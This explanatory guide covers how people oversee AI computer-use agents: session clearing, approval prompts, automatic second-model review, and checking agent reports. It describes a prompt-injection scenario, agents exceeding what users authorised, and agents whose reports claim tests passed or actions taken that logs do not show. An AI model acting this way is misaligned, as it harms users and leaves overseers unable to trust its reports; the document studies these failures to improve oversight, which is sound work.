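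Suppose a person signs in to their electricity supplier's website through ChatGPT Work, gets a tariff comparison, and has no plans to use the account again soon. If the supplier keeps people signed in for 30 days, the login could stay active for weeks after the task is done. Session lengths vary, and a website that ends idle sessions after 15 minutes would remove most of that extra time.

To end the session, the person opens ChatGPT's settings, selects "Cloud browser", and clears the data for that website. Signing out on their own laptop would not normally end it, because the cloud browser keeps its own cookies.

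| | Cleared at 6 p.m. the same day | Left open for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| How long the agent can enter without a login | 8 hours | 720 hours |
| Tasks that run while the account is open | Perhaps 2 | Perhaps 60 |
| What the agent can read in that time | Bills, home address, energy use | The same |
| Extra effort | A minute in the settings, and a new login next time | None |

The open session lasts 90 times as long, but the risk doesn't necessarily grow by the same factor, because something has to go wrong during a task. If a malicious page has a small chance *p* of fooling the agent in each task, the chance of this happening at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000, that is about 0.02% for 2 tasks and 0.6% for 60. Both risks are low, but accepting the higher one has no benefit if the person needed the account only once. Someone who has the agent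 check their energy use every day might reasonably accept it to avoid 30 logins a month.

Suppose that on day 12 the person asks for a comparison of broadband deals, and one of the pages contains hidden instructions to copy the address and account number from the electricity account. If the session for that account is still open, an agent that follows the instructions can get in without logging in again. OpenAI's requests for confirmation might stop the agent from changing the tariff or sending the details on, but it may already have read them.

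If the person cleared the session, the agent has to pause at the electricity supplier's sign-in page and ask them to log in. The person asked about broadband, so they can recognize that this request is odd and refuse it without knowing what prompt injection is.

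## Approving actions while the agent works

After signing in, a person's next chance to object comes when the agent is about to take an important action, such as submitting a claim or sending a message. At that point a product can ask for approval, require the person to watch, or let a second AI model decide. These arrangements differ mainly in how often the person must return to the screen, and returning more often does not reliably help people catch more mistakes.

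### Prompts, watch mode and permission modes

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the 2025 agent was supposed to show a confirmation prompt before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI relied on training for this, so the prompt appeared only if the model identified an action as significant.

Watch mode suits websites where almost any click could matter. Operator required close supervision on email and financial sites, and it paused when the person was inactive. OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later version of Operator, lists watch mode as a defence against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. The software can detect whether someone is at the computer, but not whether they are reading. Having to watch also removes much of the reason to delegate. A person might accept it for a two-minute task in their bank account, but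 probably not for an hour of sorting invoices.

A permission mode settles in advance which actions need a person's approval. Claude in Chrome has three:

| Mode | Earlier name | Who checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The person |
| Automatically approve | None given | Claude's own safety check, which can block the action or ask the person |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nobody |

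The first mode works differently in the two versions of the extension's side panel. In the older version, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. Once the person approves the plan, Claude works freely within it, except for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer version, which runs on Cowork, Claude doesn't propose a plan but asks before each action, and the person can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Someone who moves to the newer panel and keeps the same mode therefore has to approve many separate actions instead of one plan, and may be tempted to choose "Allow all for this website" to stop the requests.

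Anthropic says in its guide that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to enter sensitive information, grant authorisations or change permission settings. This seems to conflict with its description of "Skip all approvals", a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. People who choose that mode may not get these permission requests.

The newer panel starts in "Automatically approve". Anthropic announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automatic review would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. For many people who do not program, a model will therefore answer most of the approval requests they would otherwise have answered themselves.

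### How a second model reviews actions

Anthropic first built this kind of review for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and it became available to all Claude Code users in July. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
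2. For everything else, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning through it, and either clears or blocks it.
4. Claude learns why the model blocked the action and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it has to go back to the person.

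The reviewing model receives the person's messages and Claude's proposed actions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not receive the files and web pages that Claude has read, which keeps malicious text in them away from it.

In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the full process wrongly blocked only 0.4%. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

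A request such as "clear out my old newsletters" also leaves it unclear whether the agent may delete them permanently. A precise brief may therefore help both the agent and the reviewing model, since both receive it. If the person has written "don't change or cancel my November booking", the reviewer can check the proposed action against a clear instruction.

The 17% comes from an early version. After a later round of testing with the safety company Apollo Research, the share of artificial attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. All these results concern Claude Code, where the dangerous actions are mostly commands, so they are weak evidence of how well a similar check would judge a hotel booking or an awkwardly worded email.

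### Preventing problems and correcting them

Harm can be avoided if an agent never attempts a harmful action, or if the person steps in when it does. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied both possibilities with 48 participants on live websites. It compared four oversight strategies by their delegation structure and engagement level. Delegation structure is roughly how the person and the agent divide the work, for instance by agreeing on a plan first. Engagement level is how much the person takes part while the agent works.

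Strategy affected how often people faced problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. Agents attempted fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene as much once such an action was visible.

The difference matters because the remaining harm depends on both rates:

problems left = problems attempted × (1 − share corrected)

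In a hypothetical example, an agent without a plan attempts 40 problematic actions and the person corrects a quarter of them, leaving 30. With a plan, the agent attempts 20 and the person again corrects a quarter, leaving 15. The plan halves the number of uncorrected problematic actions, even though the person is no better at catching them.

A plan probably prevents problems because it settles questions that the agent would otherwise guess at. A plan approved earlier offers little help once the agent has gone wrong, because the person then has to pick out one action among many, recognise that it needs a decision, and respond in time. Someone who thinks they are looking at an ordinary form won't know to press the stop button. From participants' accounts, Chen, Zhang and colleagues concluded that people needed the right controls but also needed to see that a risky moment called for their judgement.

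These results seem more favourable to plans than those of He and colleagues, whose participants trusted most flawed plans and rarely improved them. Both results can be true, because an agent may stray from the task less when it has a plan to follow, even if the person only glances at the plan before approving it. Today's agents are also much better at following a plan than the GPT-3.5-turbo agent in the earlier experiment.

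Participants did not rate any one strategy above the others. The clearest differences between contexts were in trust, so a company can't assume that people who trust an arrangement in one context will trust it in another.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Some risky moments are hard to recognise because a website's designers have disguised them. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites modelled on shops, social media and video services, each containing one dark pattern.

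Six agents first worked through the sites on their own. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the traps and stopping to ask the user about the other five. The agents seldom showed signs of recognising a trap, and often avoided one only because they had picked the first or cheapest product. Two noticed a ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task.

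The researchers then recruited 22 people, nearly all with a degree, who did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. To supervise, they watched recordings of Operator at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal. The table gives the share of people who avoided some of the traps.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
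|---|---|---|
| An extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| A consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Simple average of all 16 patterns | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four where everyone avoided the trap anyway, and a decline in two. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one person's decision moves it by roughly nine points.

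Operator probably accounts for part of the improvement. It had avoided 11 of the traps by itself, so a supervisor could avoid those by not intervening. The five traps it had asked about, which are the last five listed before the average in the table, are a better test of human judgement. People avoided these about 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising. If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, supervisors still failed to avoid these traps almost half the time at the points where it would have asked them.

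Supervisors often avoided traps they had not identified because they cautiously ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling to the end of the terms and conditions. The study rightly counted this as avoiding the trap, but at home it would also leave the task undone.

Supervision made it harder to pay attention to the website. The agent's text appeared on one side of the screen and the live view on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something. When asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, participants said no 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Those supervising were busy interpreting the agent and tended to look only at the product or tab it had chosen.

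Participants were also frustrated when Operator chose between several reasonable products without asking them. One accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and thought they might be too small. Operator did ask before placing an order, but a prompt at the checkout comes too late for someone who never saw the alternatives. Participants were happy for the agent to search and fill in forms, but one wanted to choose from its top three options.

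### Pausing when there is a real choice

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that pauses at these earlier choices. They designed it for blind and low-vision people, who may have difficulty noticing what an agent passes over. Sighted people who leave the agent to work alone are in a similar position.

The project began with a week-long field study in which four blind or low-vision people used a simpler browser agent. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, it had gone ahead although the person's wishes were unclear. In 107 of these, the request lacked something important, such as a travel date, and in 75, several options fitted equally well. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. In 95% of the unclear cases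 discussed in later interviews, participants had not realised they had a choice.

At each step, Morae asks itself whether several options match the request and whether the request is missing something. It then follows these rules:

- If it still has an essential action to take, such as sorting the products by price, it does that first.
- If the person's wishes are unclear and it has enough information to explain the choice, it pauses.
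- If their wishes are unclear but it lacks that information, it gathers more.
- Otherwise it carries on.

When Morae pauses, it describes the options and creates buttons or boxes for the answer. These remind people what to specify, as a booking form does.

The researchers compared it with Operator on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
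| Success on tasks that needed none | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Share of its pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of necessary pauses that it made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Morae missed three in ten necessary pauses, and four in ten of the pauses it made were unnecessary or too early. It was better than Operator at noticing when there was a choice to make but worse at proceeding when the task was clear, so their overall success rates were almost the same, at 55% and 53%.

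Ten other blind or low-vision participants tried everyday tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor, and all of them nevertheless preferred Morae. On average, they made 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae and 3.0 with Operator, and completed 5.5 tasks compared with 3.9. Tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator, mainly because participants spent time making decisions that Operator had made for them.

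Morae's better results can't be attributed to its pauses alone, because it also used sounds to announce what it was doing, while Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser that participants' screen readers could not read. Preferences also differed. One participant was comfortable letting the agent continue alone but thought other people would want more pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest a sensitivity setting that would make the agent pause more readily at a payment page than during ordinary scrolling.

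### What a 93% approval rate shows

A third of the technical users surveyed by Salerno and colleagues had noticed approval fatigue in themselves. Anthropic reported in its engineering post that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this high acceptance rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

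That acknowledgement weakens the argument considerably. Suppose 100 prompts include two harmful requests, and four people answer them differently.

| Approver | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only what is harmful | 2 of 2 | 0 of 98 | 98% |
| Reads everything and also refuses five harmless actions they don't want | 2 of 2 | 5 of 98 | 93% |
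| Reads nothing and refuses seven requests at random | 0.14 of 2, on average | 6.86 of 98, on average | 93% |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 0 of 2 | 0 of 98 | 100% |

The second and third people have the same approval rate, but the second catches every harmful request and the third catches hardly any. The first person approves more often than the third but is a far better safeguard. An approval rate depends mostly on how many of the requests are harmless. To measure attention, someone has to know which requests are harmful and count how often people refuse them.

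In a test commissioned by Anthropic, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and swapped one permission prompt in each session for one requesting a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

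This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%, though it comes from a company explaining why it had made automatic review the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people might be more careful when protecting their own work. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

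Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why the rate started so low. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may have trusted the tool, failed to understand the command, or wanted to finish the job. Showing them fewer prompts of the same kind would solve only part of the problem.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Still, people can judge whether a plan matches what they want more easily than whether a command is safe.

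### Fewer prompts, or none

One argument for fewer approval prompts is that people have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a resource that runs down, and finds that sending too many actions to a tired reviewer can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with permission checks bypassed.

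In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that people who approve an agent's actions are also trying to get their own work done. They tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and find it hard to switch from quick, habitual answers to careful thought mid-task. The researchers want developers to add friction at strategic points so that people stop and think. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that an interruption helps only if the person engages with it instead of clicking out of habit. A step that only reads information may need no interruption, while one that changes something may need confirmation.

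In their framework for securing computer-use agents, Chen and colleagues propose asking the user for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's normal scope. They think designers should decide explicitly how to handle payments, deletions and messages, though these don't all need the same treatment.

The main reason to keep some approval prompts is that checking afterwards can be too late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives emails to other people and financial transactions as examples of irreversible actions. The paper argues that people need a way to intervene in real time if reviewing such actions afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To make the wait less annoying, it suggests that the agent hold back only the steps that depend on the person's answer and continue with the rest. For example, the agent could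 carry on sorting holiday receipts while a refund claim awaits approval.

Automatic review can't replace every approval prompt, however accurate it becomes. It can judge whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the request, but it can't tell that an agent is buying the wrong size of bin bag when only the person knows which size they want. Even for dangerous actions, Anthropic acknowledges that people who now check each one carefully might be worse off with automatic review, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

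Making the person who clicked "Allow" responsible for the result is a bad reason to keep a prompt. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see enough of what it does, and have real control in time to use it. Otherwise, they risk becoming "liability sponges". Anthropic already holds users responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, so users who can't understand a prompt are responsible for actions they have little control over.

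The best compromise is to leave reading and easily reversed changes to automatic review, and to ask the person about payments, messages to other people, permanent deletions and real choices between options. Claude in Chrome's modes don't quite offer this. Anthropic advises people to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, for work involving money, messages or important files. Someone who switches back to manual approval to check one outgoing email must also approve the clicks that lead up to it.

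### What a useful prompt tells the person

A request to "click Submit on this page" describes what the agent will do with the mouse. A person who does not program needs to know what will happen as a result, who will receive something, what it will cost, and whether they can undo it. For the refund claim from the cancelled Lisbon flight, a better prompt might contain the following:

| Information | What the prompt could show | Mistake it could reveal |
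|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Claims £186 back on the card you paid with | The agent has left out the £30 for the suitcase or accepted a voucher |
| Recipient | Sends your name, booking reference and claim to the airline | The form belongs to a claims company |
| Cost | No fee, and no change to your other bookings | The agent has agreed to a charge or given up the November flight |
| Undoing it | You can't edit the claim after sending it | The person wanted to check the receipts first |

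The person can compare each line with what they asked for without knowing how the agent works. Button labels can also help, since "Send claim for £186" is harder to approve absent-mindedly than "Allow".

The prompt should also mention anything the agent has already accepted. A person who sees only the correct amount and recipient would not know that a ticked box on the previous page had signed them up for marketing. Tang and colleagues recommend showing which parts of a page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. They did not test this, and a full list would be too long to read at every step. But one line about a ticked consent box would have been useful on several of the websites in their study.

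As far as possible, the software should copy the amount and recipient into the approval prompt directly from the form. If the agent writes the whole prompt, it may repeat its own mistake. For example, an agent that has misread £156 as £186 will ask for approval to claim £186. Anthropic keeps Claude's explanations from its automatic reviewer to avoid a similar problem, and people who approve actions need the same protection.

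Software can't always tell whether an action is reversible, because that may depend on an airline's rules or on how quickly someone opens an email. When it can't tell, the prompt should say so. "You may not be able to withdraw this claim" gives the person a reason to check the form, whereas a reassuring guess would encourage them to approve it.

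## Checking what the agent did

An approval prompt describes an action that hasn't happened yet. Someone who approves a £186 refund claim still needs to find out whether the airline received it, and whether it was for the right amount and for money rather than a voucher. Other people come back to an agent that has worked for an hour without asking them anything. Both groups have to judge the work from what the agent leaves behind.

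### The agent's account and independent evidence

How much a record proves depends on where it came from. The closing summary, the plan and often the caption beside each step are the agent's own account of its work, because a language model writes them. The software around the model carries out each action and logs it at the time. A changed file or an email from an airline exists regardless of how the agent describes it.

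| What a person can open | Where it comes from | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | The agent | The result as the agent understands it | Anything the agent got wrong or left out |
| Plan steps | The agent | The intended route | Whether each step worked |
| Action list | The surrounding software, though the agent often writes the captions | Which pages, files and commands the agent used | What a website did after a click |
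| Screenshots | The surrounding software | What was on the screen at that moment | Anything further down the page, or between two screenshots |
| Replay | The same screenshots or a recording, played in order | How one step led to the next | The same gaps |
| Sources | The agent chooses the page, but someone else wrote it | Whether the page supports the answer | Filters the agent applied, and better pages it never opened |
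| Changed files and accounts | The program or website that holds them | How things stand now | How they got that way |

Changed files and accounts are the best evidence of the outcome, but looking at them may not reveal errors. If an agent turns 30 receipts into a spreadsheet, anyone who opens the file can see that it has 30 rows, but they have to compare the amounts with the receipts to know whether they are correct.

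Products differ in which of these records they offer. The old ChatGPT agent let people switch between an activity view, which showed the agent's reasoning and actions, and a desktop view, which showed the windows it was using. The screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the person deleted it.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They matched each claim in an agent's closing report to the log of its actions. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions.

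Much of this incompleteness is unavoidable, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report is not a useful sign that the work went badly.

About a third of those few claims described an outcome, such as "All tests pass". In one session with that claim, the agent had searched through the test files but never run a test. In another session, the agent reported creating a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no such action. These examples do not show how often agents make false claims. The researchers had an AI model judge whether the log supported each claim, but it often disagreed with a human checker, and they drew no conclusions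 from its verdicts.

They also tested whether reports resembled the agent's plan more than its actions:

resemblance to the plan = share of the report's steps that fit the plan − share that fit the log

The score is the share of a report's steps that fit the plan minus the share that fit the log. Steps fit if they are of the same broad type, such as reading or writing, and come in the same order. If all four steps in a report fit the plan but only two fit the log, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median score was zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log. But the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan (a correlation of 0.55).

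This means that a person who compares the plan they approved with the closing summary may be falsely reassured when the two match. The agent wrote both, and it may have done something else in between. The measure is coarse and covers only coding agents, so the pattern may be weaker for bookings or paperwork.

### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington ran three studies of how well people check an agent that shows nearly everything it does (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). The agent, Magentic-UI, is a research system that operates a browser, runs code and works with files. Its trace includes the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company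 who already had some experience with agents.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people who delegate usually want to do something else meanwhile. Participants and their agents got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, and five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong.

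The one faulty pizza order shows that an agent's account of its actions can differ from the evidence. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay less. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

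Participants could not necessarily have prevented all ten failures by spotting errors, because the agent was slow and sometimes incapable. It failed to find resident prices even when participants asked for them. But the full trace clearly did not make important mistakes easy to see.

The researchers then designed three shorter displays and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether finished answers were correct. The original trace was still available beside each display.

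| Display | What it contains | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A short explanation with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of choices the agent made by itself | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

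The ranking is plausible but weakly supported. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so only three judgements separate each display from the next. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and some sets may have been easier. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared, and a newer model would make different mistakes.

The checklist, the most successful display, was also less independent of the agent than it looked. The researchers wrote it by hand, but they ticked a requirement if the agent's trace indicated that it had been met, even when the trace was wrong. The checklist was therefore mostly the agent's own account, put in a better order and with screenshots added.

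### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist, the assumptions and the full trace in one display. Clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the original display and four with the new one. All the answers came from runs with GPT-5, and half were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

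The researchers reported their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much the individual results vary:

g = (average with the new display − average with the original) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples

For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer averaged 271 seconds with the original display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which the correction changes to −0.65. The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

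| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error went unnoticed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

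A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for participants' confidence only just excludes zero. All the others include zero, so the new display may have made no difference to speed or accuracy. With 12 participants, none of these numbers is precise.

Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants rejected fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one, and caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either. With the new display, however, they felt surer that the 11 wrong answers they missed were right.

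### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. A reasonable process is some evidence of a right answer, because an agent that starts on the wrong website will probably give the wrong answer. But an agent can also choose all the right steps and carry one of them out badly.

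A check is useful when it gives different results for right and wrong answers, but an agent's steps often look sensible in both cases. In an invented example, an agent gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its process looks reasonable for 95 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer with a reasonable-looking process accepts 175, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate falls only from 50% to 46%.

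People also check the parts that are easiest to check. Nearly all participants in the last study checked things that were clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, for example, the multiplication could be correct even though one of the prices was a guess. The researchers suspect that green ticks may also have made people more confident.

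More detail doesn't solve this, because it also adds material irrelevant to the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need in order to check the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed. The others were mostly page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Omissions are also hard to spot in a complete log, because a page the agent never opened has no entry.

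A shorter summary leaves out the failed attempts, but it may also leave out the step where the agent estimated a price. In the study of three displays, the flowchart focused most on process and did worst when the agent's answer was wrong. Yet people felt lost when a display told them too little about the process, and they opened the original trace most often when using the checklist. On average, they ranked the trace last for overall preference but first for how useful they expected it to be in checking. They seem to want the details available without having to read them all.

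Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, which picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them as working pages, with the relevant parts in red. It keeps the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position, which an ordinary source link often loses. If an agent looked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, for example, a link might open an unfiltered list, whereas HANSEL would show the city and filters the agent had used. The person could then correct the city on the page itself.

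In a test with 14 people, half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with a tool called HANSEL and 168 seconds with the agent's full log and source links. With the log and links, participants often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. HANSEL users could often skip this, and they finished half of their successful checks without leaving the tool.

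The effect on accuracy was again uncertain. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer 17 out of 28 times (61%) with the log and links and 19 out of 28 times (68%) with HANSEL. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some people checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. HANSEL also missed about one in seven of the pages that human reviewers had marked as evidence, so a person who trusted its selection completely could overlook something important.

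Showing live pages is still a better idea than adding another summary, because the person sees the website itself rather than the agent's description of it. Live pages can also reveal when an answer is not based on any page. One agent, asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from its general knowledge. That would be obvious from a display with no evidence pages, but not from a fluent answer alone.

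### The aquarium passes with invented prices

Suppose the family lives in Seattle and the two-year-old gets in free. All the prices here are invented. Annual passes for the whole family cost $350, whether or not they live in Washington. The saving is:

4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − $350

| Calculation | Adult ticket | Child ticket | Four visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer, with visitor prices and a guessed child price | $40 | $34 | $456 | The passes save $106 |
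| With the real visitor price for a child | $40 | $28 | $432 | The passes save $82 |
| With the real resident prices | $32 | $20 | $336 | The passes cost $14 more |

The residency assumption is a worse mistake than the guess, even though the agent made up the guessed number and took the $40 price from the aquarium's website. The guess changes the answer by only $24 and leaves the advice the same, while the residency assumption changes the answer by another $96 and reverses the advice. The assumption would have been correct for a family from Oregon.

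| Display | Does it reveal the guessed child price? | Does it reveal the residency assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: "You would save $106" | No | No |
| Flowchart: find ticket prices, find pass price, calculate | No, because every step is sensible | No |
| Citations | Yes, if the person notices that no source contains $34 | Probably not, because the source does contain $40 |
| Action list and screenshots | Yes, if the person searches for $34 and can't find it on any page | Perhaps, if a screenshot shows an empty box for Washington residents |
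| Requirements | Yes, if "Find the child's price" has a question mark instead of a tick | No, because the request did not mention where the family lives |
| Assumptions | Yes, if the agent lists its estimate | Yes, if the agent lists it |
| The aquarium's own booking page | Yes, once the person adds a child | Yes, if the person notices the box for residents |

The list of assumptions is the only part of the agent's account that could reveal both problems in two short lines, but the agent has to recognise that it has assumed something. In the studies, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium came from outside Washington, because residents had to tick a box to get their price. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in the state. The agent's assumption depended on the website's design rather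 than on information about the family.

Looking at the booking page is the most reliable check and takes a minute or two. It also repeats most of the original task, so it makes sense mainly when the person is about to spend $350.

### A checking order for people who do not program

The steps below start with the cheapest. They follow from the results above, but none of the studies tested them as a procedure.

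1. Compare the result with the original request, not with the agent's plan. Count things where possible. If 142 files went in and 128 came out, ask what happened to the rest.
2. Open the thing that was supposed to change, such as the finished file, the shopping basket, the "Sent" folder or the booking in the airline account. For a claim or purchase, look for a confirmation from the other party.
3. Ask the agent, "What did you assume, estimate or fail to find?" Its answer is still its own account, so use it to decide what to check and not as proof that nothing else is wrong.
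4. Pick the fact that would change the decision if it were wrong. Find it on the official website without using the agent's link, and set the date, location and other options yourself.
5. For a long list or spreadsheet, compare a few entries with the originals. Include the largest amounts and anything that looks odd.
6. Open the action list or screenshots to answer a specific question, such as "Where did $34 come from?" Reading them from beginning to end is rarely worth the time.
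7. Repeat the important part of the task by hand if a mistake would be expensive or hard to put right.

Most tasks need only the first two steps. Someone who asked for five dinner recipes can stop once the recipes look good. In the tuna recipe task, one participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough. This was reasonable because the missing recipe had no consequences.

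Checking a few entries gives less protection than people might expect. If 3 of 30 receipts have the wrong amount, checking 5 at random has a 43% chance of catching at least one. Checking 10 raises this to 72%. Comparing the spreadsheet's total with the total on a card statement may be quicker and more reliable, provided all the receipts were card payments and the errors don't cancel out.

Checking in this order also helps catch silent errors, which programmers often missed even with the code in front of them. Users can ask what would look different if the answer were wrong. A wrong total would disagree with the card statement, and an unsent claim would have no reference number in the airline account, but the agent's closing message would probably look the same either way.

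### What employers' administrators can see

Organisations may need to check an agent's work months later, for example after a complaint or a data leak. Anthropic and OpenAI sell them access to records that ordinary subscribers don't get.

Anthropic provides organisations on its Enterprise plan with transcripts of sessions with Claude, including those in Cowork and Claude in Chrome. It added Cowork later, which its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes as closing a gap in the record. According to *Retrieve session transcripts*, administrators can read the person's requests, Claude's replies, the tools it used and the text those tools returned. For sessions on an employee's own computer, they can't see images, Claude's reasoning or the results of its web searches, though they can see what it searched for. Anthropic keeps these local transcripts for six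 years by default, but captures them only while the organisation has the service switched on.

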